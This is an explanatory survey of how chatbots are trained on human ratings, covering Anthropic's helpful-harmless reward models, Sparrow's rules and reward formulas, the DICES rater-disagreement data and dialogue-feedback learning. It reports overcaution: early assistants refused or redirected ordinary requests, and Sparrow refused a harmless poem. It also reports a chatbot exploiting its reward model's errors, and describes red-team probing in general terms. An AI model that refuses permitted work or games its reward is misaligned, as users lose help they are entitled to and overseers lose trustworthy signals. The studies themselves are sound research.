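Bai and colleagues trained some reward models on only the helpfulness data or only the red-teaming data, then tested them on the other collection. These models got far fewer than half of the pairs right, which is much worse than random guessing, so they had learned preferences that were systematically wrong for the other task. This is probably because raters usually preferred replies that engaged with the request in the helpfulness data, while engaging with the request is usually what made a reply harmful in the red-teaming data.

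Training on a mixture of both collections largely fixed this, especially in large models. The researchers suggest that such a model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. They also tried giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times the normal weight. This reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest. Adding a third dataset, about the quality of summaries, did not reduce performance, which suggests that the difficulty came from a conflict between the two goals rather than from training on varied data.

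The chatbot was harder to fix. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive message, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the red-teaming data.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. One reply explains how to force a window, and the other says "I can't answer that." The worker marks the first as more harmful, and the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. A better reply might ask what the problem is, explain why breaking in would be a bad idea and suggest phoning the neighbour. But the conversation continues from the more harmful reply each time, so later comparisons are unlikely to include anything as good. The data therefore contain examples of what the chatbot should avoid, but few of what it should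 do instead. The researchers compare the missing skill to that of a "hostage negotiator", who stays in the conversation and tries to change the other person's mind.

A flat refusal is also easy to learn, because the chatbot only has to recognise a harmful request. During training, its scores on red-teaming prompts rose to the extreme upper end of the range in the data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within their range. Bai and colleagues conclude that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also advise other developers to have red-teamers choose the best reply, although in an early trial some workers found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful ones.

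Anthropic's finished assistant still evaded some easy questions. When the researchers asked it a question from the LaMDA paper, whether one skin colour is better, it replied that it had no opinion and was there to provide objective information. This reply wasn't abusive, but it was worse than LaMDA's, which was that skin colour has nothing to do with being better or worse.

Over-optimisation also appeared in the scores. The researchers divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of these models to train the chatbot. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit that model's errors. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100,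 so it usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

The method still worked well on average. Crowdworkers preferred the combined assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers 56% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that many of the writers' prompts were easy. An assistant trained only for helpfulness did better when workers judged helpfulness alone, but it was much easier to provoke into harmful replies.

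### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind built Sparrow to answer factual questions and follow-up questions, with access to Google Search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a prompt that demonstrated good behaviour. They based their rules on published research about harmful language, common failures of the prompted model and, for rules about professional advice, the views of an in-house legal expert. Each rule had to be short and make sense to a rater who hadn't read the others.

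| Group | Rules | Example | Ratings collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalisations about groups | 1,061 |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | No threats | 2,449 |
| Posing as human | 4 | No claims to have feelings or opinions | 11,904 |
| Misinformation and professional advice | 7 | No financial advice | 7,564 |
| General harm | 1 | Nothing that could harm the user or anyone else | 955 |
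| Helpfulness | 4 | No needless repetition | 3,589 |

About 43% of the ratings concern whether Sparrow posed as a human, and only 13% concern stereotypes, hate or harassment. Glaese and colleagues targeted the more harmful rules later and limited how often raters saw them, to protect the raters.

One of Sparrow's rules forbids insults to the user, so the rude sourdough reply would break it with the word "genius". LaMDA's safety rules probably didn't cover that insult. No rule requires kindness, so the curt reply would pass. The warm reply might pass too, because the rule on plausibility covers only obviously false statements. To tell those two apart, Sparrow's training relied on a separate judgement of which reply was best.

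### Choosing the best reply and breaking one rule

In the preference task, raters read an unfinished conversation with several possible continuations, usually four, and picked the best. A model had written both the user's messages and the replies, and raters sometimes chose between possible user messages instead of replies. For factual replies, they also saw the passage Sparrow had found on the web. Before choosing, they judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it.

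In the other task, adversarial probing, each participant received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation. The same person then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" answers and grouped the rest as either broken or followed. They collected 14,576 of these conversations.

DeepMind trained its raters more formally than Anthropic did. All of them lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had a degree. They worked through a tutorial with model answers, and the researchers used rating data only from those who passed at least three-quarters of the comprehension checks. Even so, when comparing three replies, raters agreed on the best one only 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44, which is close to the estimate for InstructGPT.

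### Two reward models and one reward

Glaese and colleagues trained a separate kind of reward model for each task. The preference reward model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two replies. If the replies have scores r_1 to r_k, then

P(rater chooses reply i) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_k)).

The researchers added a reply from another conversation to every comparison, so that the model would learn to penalise off-topic replies. Raters could also mark all the options as bad. In that case, training treated an imaginary reply with a score of zero as the winner, which pushed the scores of the real replies below zero.

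The rule reward model takes a conversation followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a rule, which is written out in full. The model's probability for "Yes" is the score. LaMDA rated its replies in a similar way, but used the name of a criterion instead of a full rule. Because one model handles all the rules, what it learns about threats can also help it recognise harassment.

Reinforcement learning then combines the scores. For each reply, Sparrow's reward is

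R = preference + (rule_1 + … + rule_n)/n − βT − γI.

preference is the preference score, rule_i is the score for following rule i, and n is the number of rules. T is the length of the reply in tokens, which the formula multiplies by a small constant β to discourage rambling. I is 1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise, and γ is a large constant. The preference and rule scores have different ranges, so the researchers first rescale them by subtracting a running average and dividing by the standard deviation.

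Averaging over the rules reduces the effect of any single violation. If there are 23 rules and the score for one falls by 4.6 standard deviations while the others stay the same, the reward falls by 0.2. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations in the preference score would cancel this.

Sparrow was trained partly on conversations in which it wrote both the user's messages and its own replies. It started from a set of questions, from real conversations or from hostile questions that Chinchilla had generated. When the researchers trained on preference scores alone, raters liked the replies much more, but Sparrow broke the rules more often, so the conflict that Bai and colleagues had found appeared here too. The rule scores and the hostile questions each reduced violations, and using both worked best.

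In use, Sparrow also reranks. It generates eight replies, four of them based on search results, and picks the one with the highest value of

e^r / (e^r + e^a) × (p_1 × … × p_n)^(1/n),

where r is the reply's preference score, a is the average preference score, and p_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. A safe reply of average quality scores 0.50. Suppose that another reply is one point better than average but has only a 5% chance of following one of the 23 rules, and certainly follows the rest. It scores 0.73 × 0.88, or about 0.64, and wins. The safe reply would win only if that 5% were below about one in 6,000. LaMDA's safety threshold would have removed the second reply straight away, whereas Sparrow's formula lets a better answer make up for a probable violation.

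### Specific questions against a general one

Glaese and colleagues used the general harm rule, which forbids statements that could harm the user or anyone else, to test whether detailed rules were worth the effort. They collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model, before any training on feedback. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it do anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule, including the general one, with two people rating each combination and nobody applying more than five rules to the same conversation.

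Participants who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people given the general task seldom thought to ask for, although the rule was on their list. Developers who lack data on a problem can therefore direct raters to it.

Raters also agreed more about specific rules than about the general harm rule. When the researchers combined the specific answers into one judgement of whether the model had broken any specific harm rule, alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59). For the general rule on the same conversations, it was 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46). But specific wording does not guarantee agreement. Raters agreed little about microaggressions, which are subtle signs of bias, and agreement on the general rule was about average when the researchers compared the rules one by one. Some of the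 gain may also reflect easier questions, because people can usually tell whether a chatbot claimed to have a body, even if they disagree about whether that is harmful.

The specific answers made better training data too. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. One considered each rule separately and reported the highest probability of a violation, while the other learned only a single label, safe or unsafe. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random conversation with a violation than to a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

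| Training data | Rule by rule | Single label |
|---|---|---|
| About 190 conversations | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| About 380 conversations | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The rule-by-rule classifier did better with half of the data than the other classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters when someone has to read or provoke abuse to produce each example. The rules may not account for the whole difference, because the two classifiers also produced their answers differently. The rule-by-rule classifier predicted the words "Yes" and "No", while the other used a new output layer that had to be trained on a few hundred conversations.

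A general question is still useful. At least 19 of 566 conversations that probed the general rule, only about 3%, revealed harms that no specific rule covered. (The paper gives the number of general probes as 540 elsewhere and does not explain the difference.) All 19 involved misinformation or information hazards, such as the disclosure of private or dangerous facts. A rater who checks only the listed rules has nowhere to record such harms. A developer can use the general question to find new kinds of harm and then write specific rules for them.

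### What improved and what did not

Participants who tried to make the final version of Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This figure covers 18 rules, excluding the general harm rule and the four helpfulness rules. It depends on the participants' effort and skill, and on their own reports of whether they succeeded. Of the versions tested, the one that combined reinforcement learning with reranking did best at both resisting these attempts and pleasing raters.

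When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a prompted version that always searched. As with LaMDA, a supported answer could still be false. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, Sparrow said they burn them down and cited a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, some of the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers to be true or mostly true.

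The training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Sparrow often found web pages that supported medical claims or even stereotypes, and repeated them. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

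The shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the rules on threats and sexual aggression received fewer ratings (517 and 284) than those on insults and medical advice (562 and 1,168), yet they aren't on the list of failures. The third cause is more convincing for medical advice. Someone who asks what to take for a headache will probably prefer a reply that tells them, and a rater who has never seen the rule has no reason to choose a reply that sends the person to a doctor.

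Sparrow also applied some rules too broadly. When a user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it refused, saying it was only a computer program and had no opinions or feelings. When asked what the lines on "your palm" mean, it answered that it had no body. Both replies resemble the rules against posing as human, on which raters had given by far the most feedback. Written rules thus also led to evasiveness, though of a different kind from that of Anthropic's assistant.

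### Unfairness across many replies

Glaese and colleagues distinguish instance harms, which someone can identify from a single example, from distributional harms, which appear only in a chatbot's overall behaviour. A reply that says women make bad scientists is an instance harm. If a thousand users each ask for the name of a notable scientist and the chatbot names a man 950 times, the harm is distributional. Each reply is accurate and polite, so a rater who sees only one has nothing to object to.

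The reward has the same limit, because reinforcement learning raises the average score of individual replies. If a correct answer scores 1 whether it names Marie Curie or Niels Bohr, a chatbot that names men 95% of the time has the same average as one that names men half the time. Ratings of single replies, however many the developer collects, cannot distinguish the two chatbots unless someone also counts the names.

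Training can make such an imbalance worse. Suppose the reward model scores men's names 0.1 higher than women's, a difference that a rater would hardly notice between two replies. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, as in Sparrow, the optimal chatbot multiplies the odds of naming a man by e^(0.1/0.2), or about 1.65. An even split then becomes 62 to 38 in replies read by thousands of users.

To measure distributional harms, the researchers needed many answers at once. They used sets of questions that a model can answer either in line with a stereotype or against it. For example, in "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car", "she" must be the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the customer. Their bias score was

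s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype) / (all answers that fit or contradict it) − 1.

The score is 0 if half the answers fit the stereotype and 1 if all of them do. On one set of pronoun questions, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10, meaning the share of stereotyped answers rose from 53% to 55%.

The effect was clearer on questions that do not contain enough information to answer, where the correct response is "I don't know". For these, the researchers multiplied s by the share of questions that the model answered anyway. The average score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, and it rose in 10 of the 11 categories of people. Most of this increase came from the model guessing more often. Correct answers of "I don't know" fell from 87% to 65%, so wrong answers nearly tripled. The bias score divided by the error rate fell from about 0.38 to 0.29, so wrong answers were, if anything,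 slightly less slanted than before. These results may not match what ordinary users would see, because the researchers had to show the models five solved examples first. Without them, the prompted model declined to answer any of these questions.

The results for Anthropic's assistant call for similar caution. After training, it wrote more positively about every racial and religious group the researchers tested. A model can do this and still favour the same groups over others, and the researchers could not tell whether the differences between groups had shrunk. The assistant's gender biases closely followed those of the language model it was trained from.

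### Written rules since 2022

Developers now give written rules to models as well as to raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model, guided by a short list of principles, to judge harmlessness. Much longer documents have followed. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, sets out whose instructions take priority and includes rules about manner, including one against flattering the user. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies mostly on explained reasons and the model's judgement, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies like those crowdworkers made for the HH dataset.

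## The DICES data: how raters disagree about unsafe replies

With only three safety raters for each LaMDA reply, a split vote could mean that someone had misread the question or that people held different standards. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took conversations from the same project and had far more people judge each one. (DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.)

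### Over a hundred raters per conversation

Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. No conversation had more than five turns.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in India and the US | 123, all in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
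| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 13 | 19 |

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed to recruit ten people in each of 12 groups, one for every combination of three age bands (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Every rater judged all 350 conversations. Without the 19 unreliable raters, the pool had 104 people, 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

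Raters read a conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions. Eight covered harmful content, four covered unfair bias, and the other four covered misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. Raters answered each question "yes" (unsafe), "no" (safe) or "unsure", and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

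Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, will call 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

Many of the conversations were also mild, and experts classed over 40% of those in DICES-350 as benign. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, reproduces a conversation from DICES-990. The user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some people would find that considerate and others cold, but it is hard to see how a safety rater should rate the reply.

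### Differences between groups

In one DICES-350 conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of Black raters called it unsafe but only 36% of White raters did, so a panel of only these White raters would not have produced a majority for "unsafe".

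Few differences were this clear across the whole dataset. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 verdicts from 252 raters. It estimated the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education, allowing for differences in how readily raters objected and how bad the conversations were. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. East Asian women were an estimated 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex.

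Some of these estimates come from very few raters. For the ten Indigenous raters, the predicted chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. The findings on age are contradictory. Homan and colleagues write in their results that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but in their discussion that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

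Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether members of a demographic group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. They divided Krippendorff's alpha within the group by a similar measure of agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio near 1 means the group has no distinctive shared view. To see which ratios could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated the ratios.

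| Group in DICES-350 | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latino raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Gender and age alone made no significant difference. White men had the highest ratio, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Only their ratio was still significant after correcting for the nine tests. Asian women agreed with each other less than they agreed with everyone else, so treating them as having one standard would be a mistake.

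Individual disagreement was much larger than any of these group differences. Agreement was about 0.175, less than half of what Sparrow's raters reached on its general harm rule. Given the overall mix of verdicts, that figure implies that two randomly chosen raters disagreed on roughly 43% of conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha understates agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, but no group in the table comes close to consensus.

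The evidence for differences between countries is weaker. Homan and colleagues' model has no term for country, so its results for South Asian raters may partly reflect differences between India and the United States. Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer regional patterns in D3, a set of 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after the correction. These patterns may not hold for chatbot replies, though, because rating a stranger's post is a different task.

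*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback on language models from 1,500 people in many countries, focusing on topics on which cultures disagree. It links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater and includes samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Developers can use these samples to estimate what a national population would prefer, rather than what available crowdworkers prefer. But all the participants spoke English, which limits what the data can show about other cultures.

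### Beliefs predict more than ethnicity

Demographic groups may be a crude substitute for what people believe. To test this in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, of which five were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

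Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black participants rated these posts only slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5). Based on the squared correlations, the beliefs scale accounts for about 26% of the variation between participants, and being Black or White accounts for about 1%.

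Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second study, where six people rated each of 571 posts, conservative participants rated such posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. Participants with traditional values objected more to swearing. A pool of raters balanced by ethnicity can therefore still lean heavily towards one view of what counts as toxic.

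Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for their personal impressions and gave no definition of toxicity. They acknowledge that detailed definitions might reduce the variation in ratings, although datasets made with such definitions have also shown bias against African American English.

### Carelessness, unclear instructions and different standards

Careless raters and dissenting raters both differ from the majority, so a developer can't tell them apart by disagreement alone. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, and inspected their answers before removing anyone. Removing flagged raters without that inspection would exclude conscientious people with unusual views.

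Careful raters can also misunderstand the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such misunderstandings in DICES-350. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels, such as "a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and compared them with rules fitted to the labels of Google's safety experts.

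Some raters marked replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. They judged the whole conversation instead of the reply, and clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so someone has to decide how the policy should treat them.

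Oesterling and colleagues attribute other disagreements to values. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked kindly about nature and asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The reply also changes the subject, so the disagreement could just as well come from an unclear policy. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. They also kept all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may be due to carelessness.

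### Twelve objections out of forty

Suppose a user who is fasting for Ramadan says they are hungry, and a chatbot replies, "Have a burger. Nobody's counting." Forty raters judge the reply, ten of them Muslim. Eight of the Muslim raters and four of the other thirty call it unsafe. In another conversation, the chatbot says that week-old cooked rice is fine if you reheat it, and three Muslim raters and nine others call that reply unsafe. Each reply gets 12 unsafe votes out of 40, so both pass a majority vote.

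A developer could train a model to predict any of the following:

| What the model learns to predict | Burger joke | Rice advice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | safe | safe |
| Share of raters who object | 30% | 30% |
| Share of Muslim raters who object | 80% | 30% |
| Share of other raters who object | 13% | 30% |

The usual training penalty for a predicted probability p is

−s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p),

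where s is the target. The penalty is lowest when p equals s. With the majority label, s is 0 for both replies, and training pushes the model towards certainty that nobody should object. With the share of votes, the model learns that 30% of people object to each reply, but not that the objections to the joke come mostly from one group. Training on all forty ratings as separate examples has the same result unless the model also learns who gave each one. Only separate predictions for each group distinguish the two replies.

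Small panels make the majority label even less reliable. If a developer draws five raters at random from a large pool with the same proportions, 24% of panels will include no Muslims. About one panel in six will call the joke unsafe, and about one in six will call the rice advice unsafe, so the label depends partly on which raters are drawn. Separate predictions also suffer from small samples. Eight of ten Muslim raters objected, but the true share of Muslim raters who would object could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

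### Training on separate ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether keeping raters' disagreement in the data produces a better chatbot. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the replies that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters differed on about 85% of the replies. Even among the replies that people rated as emotionally aware, 21% counted as toxic.

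The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. They combined the ratings in five ways and compared the trained models with the same models before DPO.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
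| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The second claim is harder to support from these numbers, because averaging also hides who objected, yet it achieved about 95% of the best result. The benefit may come from keeping the strength of people's objections, which a vote discards. With three raters and five possible answers, many replies would have had no majority. The poor result for full agreement may reflect a lack of data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of the replies.

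The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the method of combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while using separate ratings instead of majority votes lowered the score by 0.084. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did all the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores reflect a single standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether the groups that are outvoted would have preferred the chatbot trained on separate ratings.

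### One product, one policy

The case for a majority label is mostly practical. A public chatbot needs one policy that its developer can explain and test, and conflicting labels make such a policy harder to develop. Voting also reduces random mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote of five raters is right 84% of the time.

Giving every group a veto also has drawbacks. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the model flags whatever any of these groups finds harmful. Each added rule can only make a reply count as more unsafe, which makes refusals more likely, and Anthropic's early assistants had already become unhelpful by refusing too readily. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that if conservative raters also had a veto, their objections to African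 American English could lead a chatbot to treat the ordinary speech of many Black users as toxic.

However, the benefit of voting depends on raters making independent mistakes about a question that has a right answer. Thirty people who know little about Ramadan may all miss the same insult, and hiring thirty more like them won't help. A vote also doesn't reliably reproduce the developer's policy. In DICES-350, the majority differed from Google's experts on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

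I think the practical argument supports having one policy, but not throwing away the individual ratings before deciding what it should be.

A developer could, for example, block any reply that more than half of a listed group objects to, which would stop the burger joke and allow the rice advice. Someone would still have to choose the groups and the threshold, but under majority voting the make-up of the rater pool determines whose objections prevail, without any discussion. The decision about the rice advice shouldn't depend on a vote, because a food-safety expert can say whether the advice is true.

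## BlenderBot and written comments from crowdworkers

A safety label shows that a rater objected to a reply, but not what the chatbot should have said. People often provide that information in conversation, with remarks such as "No, I meant the river." Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) tried several ways of training on such remarks. Their largest experiment compared written comments with labels and corrections as training data for BlenderBot 2, one of the company's research chatbots.

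### Predicting what the teacher will say

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) begins with artificial conversations between a teacher and a learner. In one set, a few sentences describe a simulated world ("Mary travelled to the kitchen"), the teacher asks where Mary is, the learner answers and the teacher responds. Weston built ten versions of this exchange. In some, the teacher only says whether the answer is right. In others, the teacher gives the correct answer, offers a hint ("No, they are downstairs") or points to the relevant fact. Some correct answers also receive a reward, a numerical signal outside the conversation that Weston compares to a nod.

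A program that imitates only rewarded answers ignores everything the teacher says. Weston's alternative, forward prediction, trains a network to predict the teacher's next words. The network reads the story and the question and gives each candidate answer i a probability p_i. It then adds a learned marker, β, to the answer that the learner actually gave, and computes

o = Σ p_i × (y_i + β × [i is the answer given]),

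where y_i is a list of numbers representing candidate i, and the bracket equals 1 for the answer given and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 90%. If the learner said "kitchen", then o contains 90% of the marker. If the learner said "hallway", which the network considers 4% likely, o contains almost none of it. From o, the network predicts whether the teacher will say "Yes, that's right" or "No, the answer is kitchen".

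The network can't predict the teacher's words well without giving the true answer a high probability, so training it to predict them also improves its answers, even though it never has to learn that "yes" is better than "no". After training, the developer removes the layers that predict the teacher's words and uses the rest of the network to answer questions.

The learner in these conversations answered correctly at a fixed rate that Weston chose. When it was right only 1% of the time and the teacher supplied corrections but no rewards, forward prediction still trained a network to answer 99% of the story questions correctly. Imitating rewarded answers reached only 29%, because no answers were rewarded. When the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", forward prediction reached 30%, probably because nearly all of the teacher's responses were versions of "wrong". The teacher did reward correct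 answers in that version, and imitating those few answers reached 91%.

The method also depended on the learner making varied mistakes. When the learner was right half the time and the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", accuracy was 93%. It dropped to 68% when Weston made the learner answer "bathroom" in about half of its mistakes. On about 96,000 questions about films, forward prediction from corrections alone reached 53% to 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a network that imitated an expert.

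In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), the learner's answers improved during training, which made forward prediction unstable. Its accuracy over six rounds of simulated conversation was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the learner got nearly everything right, the teacher gave almost nothing but praise, and the network learned to predict praise whatever the answer. Training on equal amounts of each kind of teacher response kept accuracy at 97% or above.

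Li and colleagues then replaced the scripted teacher with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model trained on 1,000 film questions answered 10,000 more, and the workers wrote a response to each answer.

| Training | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 questions only | 33.3% |
| Rewards for every correct new answer | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction from written responses | 35.8% |
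| Forward prediction and imitation, no new rewards | 43.1% |
| Forward prediction and imitation, all rewards | 44.1% |

Almost all of the combined gain was therefore possible without new rewards. But Li and colleagues had shown the workers the correct answers, so the workers often included them in their comments, as in "A better answer would of been Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman." People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, and many conversations have no single correct reply.

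### "What should I have said instead?"

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected its own training examples while making small talk with crowdworkers. After each message from its partner, the chatbot estimated whether the partner was satisfied. If the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation continued, and the partner's message became an example of what a person would say at that point. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?"

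Hancock and colleagues trained the satisfaction estimate on 1,000 rated examples. It relied heavily on the partner's latest message, since a message like "What are you talking about?" shows dissatisfaction more clearly than the reply that provoked it. It detected 84% of the cases of dissatisfaction, and 84% of the cases it flagged were correct. The researchers also tried asking for feedback when the chatbot was uncertain what to say. This caught nearly every mistake, but only 39% of the flagged cases were correct, because a chatbot can also be uncertain when several replies would be suitable.

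The chatbot chose its replies from a stock of human messages instead of writing them. It learned to predict both ordinary replies and the answers to its question, with a special marker to distinguish the two. To test it, Hancock and colleagues had it pick the real next message in a human conversation from 20 candidates. A version trained on 20,000 human exchanges was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 answers to its question raised its accuracy to 37.8%, and also adding 60,000 messages from satisfied partners raised it to 39.7%. The gains were much smaller for a chatbot trained on 131,000 human exchanges, whose accuracy rose from 44.7% to 45.8% and then 46.3%.

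On average, training on 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as training on 60,000 messages from satisfied partners, perhaps because each answer addressed a mistake. Training the weaker chatbot on its own well-received replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

### Turning comments into replies

Even when a chatbot asks directly what it should have said, people don't always answer with a usable reply. Hancock and colleagues sorted 200 answers into four kinds:

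| Kind of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the chatbot could use unchanged | 53% | "my favorite food is pizza" |
| A suggestion containing a reply | 24.5% | "you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?" |
| An instruction | 14.5% | "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" |
| Several options | 8% | "you should have said new york, texas or maryland." |

Suppose a user asks what to cook, the chatbot talks about football, and the user objects, "You should have talked about food." If the developer copies that comment into the training data as the correct reply, the chatbot learns to answer questions about cooking by telling users they should have talked about food. The comment identifies the right topic, but it is written from the user's perspective and contains no recipe. The breakfast instruction has a similar problem, because as a reply it asks the user to answer their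 own question.

*Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy, 2020) converts comments into replies before training a chatbot on them. There were no matching pairs of comments and replies, so its system, Feed2Resp, learned from separate collections of each. One network, the generator, rewrites a comment as a reply. Another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish ordinary replies from comments, and the generator learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as an ordinary reply. The discriminator relies on phrases such as "you should have" and "tell me" to identify comments, so the generator learns to remove them.

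Trained only this way, the generator could replace every comment with an unrelated but natural remark. To prevent that, Sreedhar and colleagues also trained it to turn each rewritten reply back into the original comment, which is only possible if the reply keeps most of the meaning. They also trained it to return a text unchanged when the style didn't need to change.

They used the comments that Hancock and colleagues had collected and the same test with 20 candidates:

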